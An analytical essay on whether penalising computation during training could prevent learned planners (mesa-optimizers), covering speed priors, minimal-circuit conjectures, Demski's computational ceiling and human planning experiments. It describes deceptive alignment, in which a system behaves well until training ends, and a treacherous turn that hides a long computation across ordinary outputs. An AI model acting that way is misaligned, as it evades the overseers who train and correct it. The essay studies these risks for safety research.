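# Does human planning show that the cost of computation will not keep trained AI systems from planning?

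## Learned planners, and the hope that a price on computation excludes them

Training an AI system is a search for a program that scores well on some measure. The result can be mesa-optimization, in which the program itself searches, comparing possible actions or plans and choosing those that score well on an objective of its own. Engineers choose the measure but not the program's objective, and the two can differ. A capable planner with the wrong objective would be good at achieving outcomes its engineers did not want, so AI safety researchers study the conditions under which such programs appear.

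One proposed way to prevent learned planners is to penalise computation during training. Planning takes computation every time a system acts, while following a stored rule takes very little, so training with this penalty might produce systems that follow stored rules instead of planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of this idea. The standard objection is that natural selection also penalised thinking, because it uses food and time, and still produced humans, who plan.

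### How a search can produce a searcher

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training starts from weights that are close to random. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. An algorithm called gradient descent computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of sorting photographs of cats and dogs. A colour picture 100 pixels square amounts to 30,000 numbers, and training has to find a map from those numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat.

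Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer, meaning the process that searches for a system that scores well on some measure. The network that sorts cats from dogs generally does not meet the definition, because it does no such search itself, even though optimization produced it. They give the example of a bottle cap, which holds water in because a human designer searched for a shape that would, but which does no searching itself.

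If the base optimizer finds a network that searches over actions or plans, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it pursues is its mesa-objective.

The usual first example is biological. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms according to their inclusive genetic fitness, the copies of their genes they leave behind, including those in relatives. Most of the organisms it has produced carry out fixed responses, as plants do. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) describes how evolution at first built in behaviours directly, such as growing towards light or mating with anything that has a red dot on its back. Later it built in drives, such as hunger, and animals worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. Natural selection gave people hunger, for example, and their brains worked out that they could open a fridge to get a slice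 of cheese.

On this account, natural selection is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers whose objectives differ from fitness. People who decide not to have children, for example, do badly in terms of fitness but may still achieve their own goals. Mesa-optimizers were earlier called "daemons", and Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes humans as daemons of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace that word, partly because it carried human associations over to machines. They offered the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that mesa-optimizers can exist, but they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

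The common example for neural networks is a maze. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger described a network that trains on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and is rewarded for reaching the exit. Its developers then give it larger mazes with the arrow at a random spot in the middle. The network might get lost, or it might find the exit. It might also navigate the larger maze skilfully and stop at the arrow, because training happened to give it the objective of reaching the arrow. In every training maze the arrow and the exit were in the same place, so the two objectives led to the same behaviour and the same reward.

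A network that plans and a network with a large stock of rules can also behave identically throughout training, and differ only when conditions change. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal workings, so we cannot tell from good scores alone. Hubinger was most concerned about a planner that pursues the arrow but has also worked out that it is in training. Such a planner would go to the exit until training ended, because otherwise gradient descent would change its objective. He and his co-authors call this deceptive alignment.

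### Stored rules and search

Explicit planning means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting. A heuristic is a stored rule that maps a situation to an action without comparing alternatives. Which works better depends heavily on the task.

Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand possible positions, and a short list of heuristics (complete a line if you can, block the opponent's line if you must, and so on down to taking the centre or a corner) gives perfect play, so a base optimizer need not produce a planner for it. In chess, the strongest programs that Hubinger and colleagues could point to in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a tree search, which examines possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. Programmers had written the search by hand, so these programs were not mesa-optimizers. But Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network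 without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one to play chess well.

They added the condition that computation stays within reasonable limits. A table listing the best move for every chess position would play perfectly without looking ahead, but no computer could store it.

They explain the contrast between the games by asking when the space of possible policies is narrowed down. Reaching a given standard on a task requires some minimum amount of narrowing, which the base optimizer can do during training or the learned system can do when it acts. In precomputation, the base optimizer does this work once and stores the result, so the system need not repeat it. But a stored rule has to work in every situation the system might meet, and the base optimizer has to spread its effort over all of them. A planner deals only with the situation in front of it. It can also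 respond at once to a situation that never came up in training, whereas the base optimizer can correct a bad heuristic only after the heuristic has failed. These advantages matter more in more varied and branching environments.

The amount of computation that planning takes counts against learned planners. In 2019 developers used far more computation to train a typical model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a reason to expect that most networks of the time were bundles of finely tuned heuristics, with nearly all the optimization done during training.

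### What computation costs

Computation can be measured in several ways, and a penalty on one measure can leave another unaffected. Complexity theorists distinguish two of these measures using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each carry out one elementary operation. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which is the total number of operations. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another however much hardware runs in parallel. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but these need only ten rounds if each round adds pairs in parallel and passes the sums to the next.

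A shallow circuit can be very large. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a circuit can compute any function of *n* input bits at a depth of about *n* by using a lookup table that holds the correct output for every possible input, but that its size then grows exponentially with *n*. For 100 bits, the table has more than 10³⁰ entries.

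Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a network's depth to bound how much step-by-step reasoning a language model can do internally before it produces a visible word or part of one. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models, their upper bound is 11,662 steps. They also cite a result from complexity theory about planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. If widely believed conjectures hold, very shallow circuits of manageable size cannot solve the general problem. The researchers infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass from input to output.

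Energy use follows the total number of operations more closely than circuit depth, because gates that run in parallel all draw power. Computation also takes memory. Cost pressure here means any selection against systems that use more time, energy, memory or computation, whether it comes from an engineer's penalty or an animal's food supply.

All of this concerns run-time computation, which a system uses each time it acts. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the system, and a preference for short descriptions can favour a different system than a preference for little run-time computation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long and complicated maze. A program that stores every turn takes many bits to write down but almost no computation to run. A program with a general method for finding a path through any maze has a fairly short description, but it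 has to explore the maze each time it runs. A base optimizer that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training only ever included that one maze.

They expected almost every base optimizer to have some bias towards simplicity. Engineers add part of this bias on purpose, for instance by penalising large weights or by making different parts of a network share weights. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions to their data even without a penalty.

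### Why a time penalty should favour precomputation

If a bias towards short descriptions favours planners, a bias towards short running times might disfavour them. Hubinger and colleagues reason that when a base optimizer produces a mesa-optimizer, it delegates part of the work of finding good actions. A penalty on the mesa-optimizer's running time applies to this delegated work but not to the base optimizer's own work.

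Suppose, for illustration, that planning takes 10,000 operations per decision and a heuristic takes 100. Over a million decisions, the planner uses ten billion operations and the heuristic uses a hundred million. A penalty on run-time computation counts this difference but not the computation that gradient descent used to get the heuristic right. The penalty therefore favours having the base optimizer work out the relevant heuristics in advance and store them. This reasoning led to the hypothesis that penalties on description length favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on time complexity disfavour them. The hypothesis rested on this reasoning alone, without experiments.

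By the same reasoning, they expected memory to favour planners. A network that produces its answer in one pass already has an implicit time limit. If it can save intermediate results and continue from them at the next step, it has longer to compute.

They then conjectured that a Boolean circuit (one whose gates work on zeros and ones) cannot be a mesa-optimizer if it solves a problem with the fewest possible gates or the least possible depth. They called the conjecture speculative.

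The conjecture goes back to a question that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had posed a year earlier in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). He imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relying on its predictions. The search might return a daemon, an agent with its own aims that predicts well because it has realised that only good predictors survive. Once conditions change, it might make "predictions" that serve those aims. Christiano was fairly convinced that this problem afflicts Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every possible program by its length. His intuitive explanation was "too much compute", since a very short program can still do an enormous amount of reasoning. He suspected that the problem would vanish if the search selected purely for computational efficiency.

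His intuition was that a daemon always contains an unnecessary part, which considers whether to predict well and concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could have that conclusion built in and skip the deliberation. It would make the same predictions with fewer gates, and it could never reach a different conclusion.

Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. First, nobody had a precise definition of a daemon. Second, a daemon's reasoning might be so entangled (in the extreme case, cryptographically) with the useful part of the circuit that no efficient procedure could use the daemon to construct the smaller circuit. A proof would then have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it. He thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simple programs, but he expected the attempt to yield concepts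 for harder problems.

The 2019 conjecture is broader than what Christiano had suspected. He was asking about agents with ulterior motives, while the conjecture rules out every mesa-optimizer, including one that pursues exactly the objective its designers intended. Within a few months, Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even Christiano's narrower claim can fail.

### Speed priors

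Researchers usually discuss this hope under the name of the speed prior. A prior, in this setting, is a weighting over programs that someone adopts before seeing any data. Solomonoff's prior gives a program of length |*p*| bits the weight 2^(−|*p*|), so that each additional bit halves the weight and running time makes no difference. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that this assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a prior that discounts such data. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant with a simple formula:

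S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

The sum runs over all programs *p* that output the string *x*, and *t*(*p*, *x*) is the time that *p* takes. In base-2 logarithms, each program has a penalty of |*p*| + log *t*(*p*, *x*), so doubling the running time adds as much as one more bit of length. Running a thousand times longer adds about ten bits, so a program that much slower than another still has the smaller penalty if it is shorter by more than that. Schmidhuber's original version in effect counts length twice, which gives time even less relative weight.

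In general, a speed prior is a preference among programs that penalizes long running time, and usually length as well. Writers on AI alignment use the phrase more loosely, for almost any pressure in training towards less computation. A later review, *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, lists four measures that such a pressure might use: the average number of steps over all inputs, the maximum number of steps, the number of gates, and the depth. The choice matters because the fastest program and the smallest circuit need not be the same. Hubinger pointed out in the comments on his post about minimal circuits that a giant lookup table may be fast but would do very badly if judged by its number of gates.

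The version of the hope in that review concerns only deception. It is that, when a set of tasks does not require deception, the program that scores lowest on any of the four measures, among those that perform the tasks to a given standard, will not be deceptive. The supporting analogy is an employee working for a manager. An employee who thinks only about the job has less to think about than one who also considers how the work will look and whether it might lead to the manager's position.

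In practice the pressure would be an extra term in the loss function. The term could penalise the size of a network that grows during training, the average number of activations it uses per task, or an estimate of its circuit depth. Another proposal, which the review credits to Paul Colognese, rewards a network for exiting early, so that it learns to answer after as few layers as the task allows.

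## The argument from human planning, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument that natural selection penalised thinking and still produced planners has four premises:

1. Thinking was costly for the ancestors of humans, and natural selection acted on that cost.
2. Natural selection still produced explicit planners, namely humans.
3. Humans are mesa-optimizers, and their goals differ from reproductive fitness.
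4. Cost pressure in machine learning is not stronger than the pressure on human ancestors, or different from it, in any way that matters here.

If all four are true, cost pressure does not exclude mesa-optimization.

Premise 1 claims both that human thinking uses a lot of energy and that natural selection penalized this use. Physiologists can measure how much energy a brain uses, but the second claim also requires that individuals who used less energy to think left more descendants, by a margin large enough to outweigh chance. If this selection was very weak, humans evolved with almost no penalty on thinking, so they don't show that planning can survive such a penalty.

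Premise 2 depends on how people actually make decisions, and psychologists dispute how much of human thought compares alternatives and how much follows habit.

By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a planner that cared only about reproductive fitness would still be a mesa-optimizer. The claim in premise 3 that human goals differ from fitness therefore bears on whether the mesa-optimizers that do appear are dangerous, not on whether pressure to save computation prevents them from appearing.

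Premise 4 extends the argument from biology to machine learning, and it could fail in several ways. Engineers can penalize computation more heavily than natural selection did, or train on tasks that reward planning less than ancestral life did. They also use gradients, which natural selection lacks.

### Three conclusions

People who cite human planning against the speed prior may have any of three conclusions in mind:

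- Cost pressure does not guarantee exclusion. A base optimizer can produce a planner in spite of it.
- Planners are likely. A base optimizer under cost pressure will probably produce them if the task is demanding enough.
- No affordable penalty excludes planners. Any penalty strong enough to do so would leave a system too weak to be worth using.

A single example is enough to show that pressure to reduce computation does not guarantee that planning is excluded. If planning took human ancestors more computation than following rules, and natural selection did not remove it, then we cannot infer that selection for less computation removes planning merely because planning takes more. The argument rests almost entirely on premises 1 and 2. It needs premise 4 only in a weak form, which is that anyone who still thinks this pressure guarantees that neural networks won't plan must name a feature of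 training that natural selection lacked and explain why it makes the difference.

This result is modest because human planning is compatible with the hypothesis that a time penalty disfavours mesa-optimizers. Selection for using little computation may have prevented planning in thousands of lineages but not in ours. The human brain is also not a counterexample to the 2019 conjecture about minimal circuits, because there is no reason to think it is the smallest or shallowest possible circuit for what it does.

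The conclusion that planners are likely needs premise 4 at full strength, because the tasks, the cost of computation and the search method all affect how often planners appear. It also needs a premise missing from the list, that the human lineage is a fairly typical result of selection under pressure to limit computation.

For premise 1 to support the conclusion that no practical penalty on computation excludes planners, natural selection must have penalized thinking in human ancestors at least as heavily, relative to its benefits, as engineers could penalize computation without ruining their systems. In the earlier example, the planner uses 10,000 operations per decision and the heuristic uses 100. If planning earns five more points of performance, a penalty of one point per 5,000 operations leaves the planner ahead, because it loses only about two points more than the heuristic. At one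 point per 1,000 operations, it loses almost ten points more, and the heuristic comes out ahead. Human planning shows that the benefits of planning outweighed the penalty our ancestors faced, but not how much heavier that penalty could have been before planning stopped being worthwhile.

### Demski's ceiling on computation

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, made an argument from humans that does not depend on how they evolved. He asked whether a penalty on running time could rule out mesa-optimizers if the designer was free to make it harsher, and considered scores of this form:

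2^(l + f(t))

Here *l* is a program's length in bits, *t* is its running time, and *f* is a function that the designer chooses. Lower scores are better. If *f*(*t*) is log₂ *t*, the score is 2^l × *t*, called Levin complexity. The speed prior of Filan and colleagues weights each program by the reciprocal of this score. If *f* grows faster than the logarithm, long computations raise the score more.

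Each choice of *f* sets what Demski calls a computational ceiling. Suppose a program has to produce *n* bits of output. It can store them, which adds *n* to the exponent, or compute them in time *t*, which adds *f*(*t*). If we ignore the length of the code that does the computing, computing adds less than storing as long as *f*(*t*) is less than *n*. The longest computation worth doing therefore takes *f*⁻¹(*n*) steps, where *f*⁻¹ is the inverse of *f*.

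With the logarithm, this ceiling is 2ⁿ. For 1,000 bits of output that is about 10³⁰¹ steps, so the penalty excludes nothing that anyone could run. With *f*(*t*) = √*t*, the ceiling is *n*², or a million steps for the same output. A method whose running time grows with the cube of *n* would take a billion steps. Its penalty would be the square root of that, about 31,600, which is far more than the 1,000 bits needed to store the output. A designer who believed that dangerous intelligence needs cubic time or more could choose √*t* and exclude it.

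Counting logic gates sets as high a limit as the logarithm does. The smallest circuit never uses a method that needs more gates than an exponentially large lookup table, but it can use one that needs fewer. Demski pointed out that most textbook AI algorithms get useful results on problems that would naively need exponential computation, and do so with less. He therefore expected minimal circuits to implement sophisticated algorithms wherever such algorithms exist.

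Demski gave two reasons why lowering the ceiling might not help. The first is the argument from humans. A brain has the same maximum processing power for each successive output, so its total processing grows in proportion to the amount of output. In complexity theory terms, humans are "essentially linear-time algorithms". A program needs at least *n* steps to write *n* bits, so no usable ceiling can be lower than linear. He concluded that no score of this kind can rule out humanlike intelligence.

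The second reason concerns what he calls a treacherous turn, in which a system performs well during training and then competently pursues unintended goals after deployment. Suppose the turn requires one long computation, such as recovering a password from its cryptographic hash (a scrambled version that is easy to produce but extremely hard to reverse). A program that controls traffic for years could do a little of this computation alongside each ordinary output and stay under any ceiling, but it would need memory that persists from one output to the next.

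Demski concluded that there was still too little information to judge whether penalising running time makes matters better or worse. Some people had argued that it makes them worse, because a program with little time has more reason to use complex, value-driven computation to manage that time.

The argument from humans uses them as a sample program to test whether a planner can fit under the ceiling. It therefore depends on the claims that humans plan and have goals of their own, but not on whether natural selection ever penalised thinking or how rarely planners evolve. It also establishes less, because fitting under the ceiling means only that a planner beats a table of stored answers. The planner might still lose to a set of heuristics that does almost as well with far less computation.

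### Constant time or linear time?

In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, adamShimi objected that humans are constant-time algorithms, since any algorithm of a fixed size takes constant time. Complexity theory describes how running time grows as a problem gets larger. Theorists can apply it to chess by imagining larger and larger boards. But nobody has a scaled-up version of whatever problem the human brain solves, so adamShimi thought the question of how human thinking scales had no answer.

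Demski replied that he was measuring time as a function of the data a person has received. People react in roughly constant time, but their reactions depend on memory, and memory depends on their whole history. To simulate someone's response after *X* pieces of data, a computer would have to process all *X*, which takes time proportional to *X*. An algorithm that has no memory, or that sees only a fixed window of recent data, could respond in constant time. When adamShimi wondered whether a growing memory might raise the time to *X*², Demski answered that he was treating the brain as fixed in size, with a limit on what it can store.

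He granted that researchers might one day decode the brain's algorithms and find that they take, say, quadratic time in the size of working memory. He would still worry, because an algorithm that takes linear or even constant time in the data could still be a faithful enough model of a human. adamShimi accepted this as a pretty strong argument that complexity does not rule out mesa-optimizers.

Whichever label is right, the computation humans use stays under a quadratic limit if the output is long enough. That condition is important because, as the remark about fixed size suggests, growth rates leave out constants. Those constants matter to an engineer building a system of fixed size because they affect how much computation it needs.

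Suppose a humanlike program uses a million operations for each bit of output. Under the √*t* penalty, computing *n* bits adds √(1,000,000 × *n*) to the exponent, which is less than the *n* bits needed to store them only when *n* is more than a million. For shorter outputs, the stored table has the lower total. If the penalty instead adds a fixed amount for every operation, and that amount is more than a millionth of a bit, the stored table has the lower total at every length.

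Demski's conclusion therefore holds only for penalties that grow more slowly than running time, and only when the output is long enough. The penalties that engineers would add to a loss function, such as one on the average number of activations per task, are closer to a fixed amount per operation. They can exclude a program that does as much computation as a human. But they apply to all computation, whatever its purpose, so they would equally exclude a very large set of heuristics that used a million operations per bit.

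### A penalty strict enough to work

adamShimi's main reason for doubting complexity penalties is that even if mesa-optimization does not appear below some threshold of computation, that threshold may be too low for the resulting system to be competitive. Demski agreed and explained that he had left the point out because his post was a quick sketch.

This point changes what the argument from human planning has to show. If planning uses more computation than the alternatives and its advantage is finite, a large enough penalty on computation will always rule it out. The argument therefore depends on how much else that penalty destroys. In the earlier illustration, the penalty that rules out planning lowers performance by five points if planning is the only thing that changes. A real system also uses computation to recognise objects, recall facts and parse language, and the same penalty would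 apply to each of these.

We can learn little from the human case about how much would be lost without planning. Natural selection did not remove planning from the human lineage, so we cannot observe how well its members would have done without it. Plants and bacteria do not plan, yet they are extremely successful by evolutionary standards. This suggests that heuristics that take little computation are competitive for many ways of surviving and reproducing, but we don't know from this whether they would be competitive at the work people want advanced AI systems to do. An argument that no tolerable penalty on computation would exclude planners has to rest mainly on evidence about that work.

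### The sample contains only planners

The claim that planners are likely depends on how often selection under pressure to limit computation produces them. Our own existence is a poor guide to that because of an observation selection effect, which occurs when a property of something is correlated with there being an observer. *Observer selection effects* uses queues as an example. If one queue takes twice as long as another and people choose between them at random, they spend two thirds of their queuing time in the slow one. At a typical moment, most people waiting are therefore in the slow queue, even though both queues are equally popular.

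Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, applied this idea to the related argument that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to build human-level AI in the not-too-distant future. They objected that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however hard it is for intelligence to evolve on planets like it.

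The same objection applies to planning, because any being that can ask whether pressure to save computation rules out planners presumably plans. Suppose planners arise in one out of ten histories like Earth's on one theory, and in one out of a billion on another. On either theory, everyone who asks the question will find planners in their own history. That observation is therefore equally probable on both theories and gives no reason to prefer either.

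Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Some philosophers defend the self-indication assumption, which says that each person should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If the two theories agree on everything else, this favours the first by a factor of a hundred million. Critics find it implausible that our existence alone could be such strong evidence. Shulman and Bostrom looked for ways to save the evolutionary argument from their own objection, and found that whether it can be saved depends on disputed questions of this kind.

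Other species offer evidence that depends less directly on our being here to observe it. Octopuses, crows and elephants all solve difficult problems, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple, worm-like animal. This has at least three possible explanations. Humanlike intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from such an ancestor. Crow-level intelligence may evolve easily, while the step from there to human intelligence is rare and difficult. Or the ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case the selection effect applies again, because observers could only have descended from an ancestor like that.

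*A Lonely Universe*, an essay in *Inference* about life on other planets, is sceptical of such comparisons. It notes that humanlike or technological intelligence appeared only about 100,000 years ago, and takes its confinement to a single species as strong evidence that we should not expect to find it elsewhere. It also doubts that the repeated evolution of traits such as eyes and wings on Earth means they must be common on other planets.

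The selection effect does not weaken the claim that pressure to save computation can fail to prevent planning. Even if planning evolved in only one history in a billion, it evolved there despite that pressure. The selection effect also does not weaken Demski's argument from humans, which is about what a program could do within a budget, not how often a search would find such a program.

It also allows a narrower inference about cost. Observers may have to be planners, but their ancestors need not have faced a high cost of computation. Suppose that high-cost and low-cost histories are equally common, and that high cost makes planners a thousand times rarer. Then only about one planner in a thousand would have a high-cost history. If cost made no difference, half of them would. So if the cost of computation was high for human ancestors, compared with what it might have been, that is evidence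 against the idea that cost strongly suppresses planning, even if planners are rare for other reasons. This inference assumes that humans are a random draw from all planners, which is also disputed, and it is no stronger than the evidence for premise 1.

### What the analogy was for

Demski would not want the argument to rest on the evolutionary story, which he regarded as "merely illustrative". He thought the analogies in the 2019 paper had been useful motivation but had also misled some readers into believing that the problem would go away if they could show where the analogy fails. One person told him that mesa-optimizers might arise in systems selected for pursuing goals, as animals are, but not in networks that only learn to predict, such as GPT. For Demski, the core problem was that nobody had an argument that rules out mesa-optimizers, and a flaw in the analogy does not provide one.

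He makes his own case for concern without mentioning evolution. He argues that a rich space of programs contains some harmful mesa-optimizers, and that a powerful search keeps only the small fraction of programs that score very well. Some of the harmful mesa-optimizers will score that well, so the search might return one. On this view, the argument from human planning would fail if premise 4 were false, but that would not show that a computation penalty works. Someone would still have to explain why the penalty lowers the scores of all the harmful programs enough to keep them out.

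Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought this asked too little of people who worry about mesa-optimizers. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he wrote that there has to be at least a plausible case that mesa-optimizers will arise. Otherwise, giving priority to ruling them out is "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility without evidence that it deserves more attention than the alternatives. Demski conceded that he had oversold his point and that there had to be some positive reason for worry. But he was satisfied with the broad argument that mesa-optimizers are among the programs that training searches through and would score well.

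Hubinger also disagreed with part of Demski's view. He thought a training process would be significant progress if the arguments for expecting harmful systems no longer applied to it, although this might not be enough if it held only for the arguments people have thought of so far. By his standard, a computation penalty could be worth having if it removed one of the main reasons to expect planners, even without a proof that it excludes all of them.

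## Whether human thought searches over plans

Premise 2 is hard to deny in its weakest form, because people can think ahead. Someone crossing a city may picture two streets, expect traffic on one and take the other. Researchers disagree about how much comparisons like this contribute to human competence. If planning contributes only a little, humans are a weaker example of planning persisting despite pressure to save computation, because a little planning takes little computation.

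Ordinary behaviour rarely shows whether people search over plans. A commuter who drives the same way every morning may be following a habit or working out the best route each time. Habit and planning produce different behaviour when circumstances change. A habit reflects past rewards, so it changes only after the old action has begun to go badly. A planner who hears that a bridge has closed can choose another route before reaching the barrier, because the news changes the results they predict.

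### Selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an internal search. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process, and that this definition covers only what he calls selection. A selection process generates candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one. Trying a bad candidate uses some computation but does no other harm, because only the final output matters. Natural selection and the training of a neural network are examples.

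Control, in Demski's sense, works differently. A heat-seeking missile flies a single trajectory, so it cannot try ten and keep the best. It uses its sensors to correct its course, and each correction affects which corrections are possible later. A thermostat is a much simpler controller, which responds when the temperature is off target. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats. They achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings, although no part of a plant appears to represent the goal. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is and still calculate its course from a formula. A system can therefore use a model of the world to pursue a goal without comparing alternatives.

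A controller can also contain a selection process. A chess program is a controller from the outside, because it plays each game once and every move counts, but internally it examines and evaluates a great many moves. Demski wrote that search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers. He did not think that control without search is safe, because such a system might strongly pursue the wrong outcome, though not by explicitly planning to deceive anyone. A computation penalty that removed search would not solve that problem.

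He was less sure that the distinction sorts systems neatly into two groups, and suggested that it may describe two ways of analysing the same system. The distinction still identifies the evidence that matters for premise 2. People count as planners in the required sense only if they compare options in their heads before acting; skilful steering by feedback is not enough.

### Two steps to a reward

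*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which habit and planning lead to different choices. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial they chose between two symbols, each of which led to its usual coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's usual screen 30% of the time. On that screen they chose between two more symbols, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so there was always something new to learn.

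Suppose symbol A usually leads to the green screen and symbol B to the blue one. Someone picks A, happens to land on blue, and wins. A person acting from habit would be more inclined to pick A again, because a win followed it. A planner should be more inclined to pick B, because the win is a reason to visit the blue screen and B is more likely to lead there.

The habit account has a standard mathematical form called model-free learning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives it as a rule for updating a stored value *Q* for each action in each situation:

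Q ← Q + α × δ × e, where δ = reward + Q(next choice) − Q(this choice)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the value, δ measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and *e* sets how much credit each earlier choice receives. Suppose the second choice on a trial has a value of 0.4 and then gives a reward of 1. No further choice follows, so δ is 0.6. With α at 0.5 and full credit, the value rises to 0.7. If the first choice gets half the credit, the reward raises its value by 0.15. This calculation does not use the probability that A leads to green.

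A planner learns those chances and uses them to calculate what each first choice is worth. If the best option on the green screen pays 30% of the time and the best on the blue screen pays 60%, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51.

People used both habit and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, and this was clear in 14 of the 17 participants. The effect of winning also depended on whether the screen had been the usual one or the rare one, as planning predicts, and this was clear in 10 of the 17. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that blends the two kinds of value, the median person gave 61% of the weight to habit and 39% to planning.

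This is good evidence that people use what they know about how a task works, but weaker evidence that they search. Someone who had thought about the task for a while could follow the heuristic "if you win after a rare screen, switch symbols, and if you lose after one, stay", which would produce much the same pattern as planning. Even a person who does plan here has only two options to compare at the first step.

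The 39% may also underestimate how much people would plan if planning were more worthwhile. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and uses data from both that version and a newer one that rewards planning more.

### Cutting branches

A rule of thumb is harder to find for longer sequences. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move carried a fixed gain or loss. Each trial gave them two to eight moves, and they tried to get the highest total. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half of the trials, they had to commit to the whole sequence before moving.

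In 77% of choices, a model that evaluates every possible sequence to the end gave the higher value to the option people chose. A version in which people sometimes stop looking ahead early fit the choices better, and far better than a habit model did.

Some moves carried a large loss of 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the rest. The largest gain was always 140. When people imagined a sequence that ran into a large loss, they tended to stop there and ignore the later moves. Huys and colleagues call this pruning, because it cuts a branch off the tree of possible sequences. In a tree three moves deep with eight sequences, one cut near the start can remove almost half of the work.

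Pruning did no harm in the group that faced losses of 140, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided them. In the other groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the loss to a bigger gain beyond it, so pruning cost people money, but they pruned about as much anyway. In 40 of the 46 people, the estimated tendency to stop was greater after a large loss than elsewhere. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex that large losses set off even during a mental calculation, regardless of whether stopping is a good idea.

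People also showed another kind of reflex. One move lost 20 points but opened the way to the gain of 140. With at least two moves left, people correctly chose it 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could not reach the gain, and the other move would have earned 20 points. They still chose the losing move about 40% of the time, apparently because that box had often led to something good. A model that includes both reflexes correctly predicted 91% of choices.

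People in this experiment were planning, but stored responses determined which parts of the tree they looked at and sometimes overrode the result. The chess programs of 2019 worked in roughly the same way, using learned heuristics to guide a search. The evidence is indirect, because Huys and colleagues inferred the search from the choices people made at the end of it, and many different trains of thought can lead to the same choice.

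### What a step of thought is worth

Another group of psychologists got round this problem by making each step of planning visible. Their participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Each of the 16 places in the web hid a value of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely. Participants could click on a place to reveal its value, but then had to wait three seconds. Each click represented a step of thought, and the wait represented the time that step would take.

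This set-up allows an exact calculation of how much planning is worthwhile. A spider that clicks on nothing earns zero on average, whatever path it takes. If it clicks on one first step, half the time it finds a positive value, worth 7.5 points on average, and can go that way. Otherwise it finds a negative value and can take another path, which is worth zero on average. The first click is therefore worth 3.75 points, and if a click costs more than that, the best strategy is not to plan at all. Later clicks are usually worth less. After a first click that shows +5, the next click by itself adds only 1.25 points on average, because only one of the four possible values would lead the spider to a better path.

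The psychologists worked out the best possible strategy for many different prices and compared it with what people did. The 95 participants in the first experiment earned 4.94 points more per trial than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 points less than the best strategy could earn with the same number of clicks. They clicked on whichever path looked most promising 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They tended to stop clicking once one path looked much better than the next best.

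They also changed their methods when the task changed. In webs where all the large values were on the first step of each path, they compared the first steps. Where the large values were at the far end, they followed paths through to the end. When they could click on places in any order, they often started at the far end and worked backwards. In seven of the eight settings the psychologists tried, the best strategy for a planner with a cost for each planning step predicted people's clicks better than any combination of standard shortcuts did. The main exception was that people preferred to examine places in the order the spider would reach them, even in webs where this gave them no advantage.

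These results show that people can be careful about how much they plan, but they are weaker evidence of how often people plan in daily life. The values in the web changed on every trial, so participants could not use a stored rule to find the +10 and had to search to do well. The display also kept the revealed values visible, whereas someone planning in their head has to remember everything. Clicking may not be much like thinking, although the psychologists point out that their participants' habits matched those in earlier experiments without clicks.

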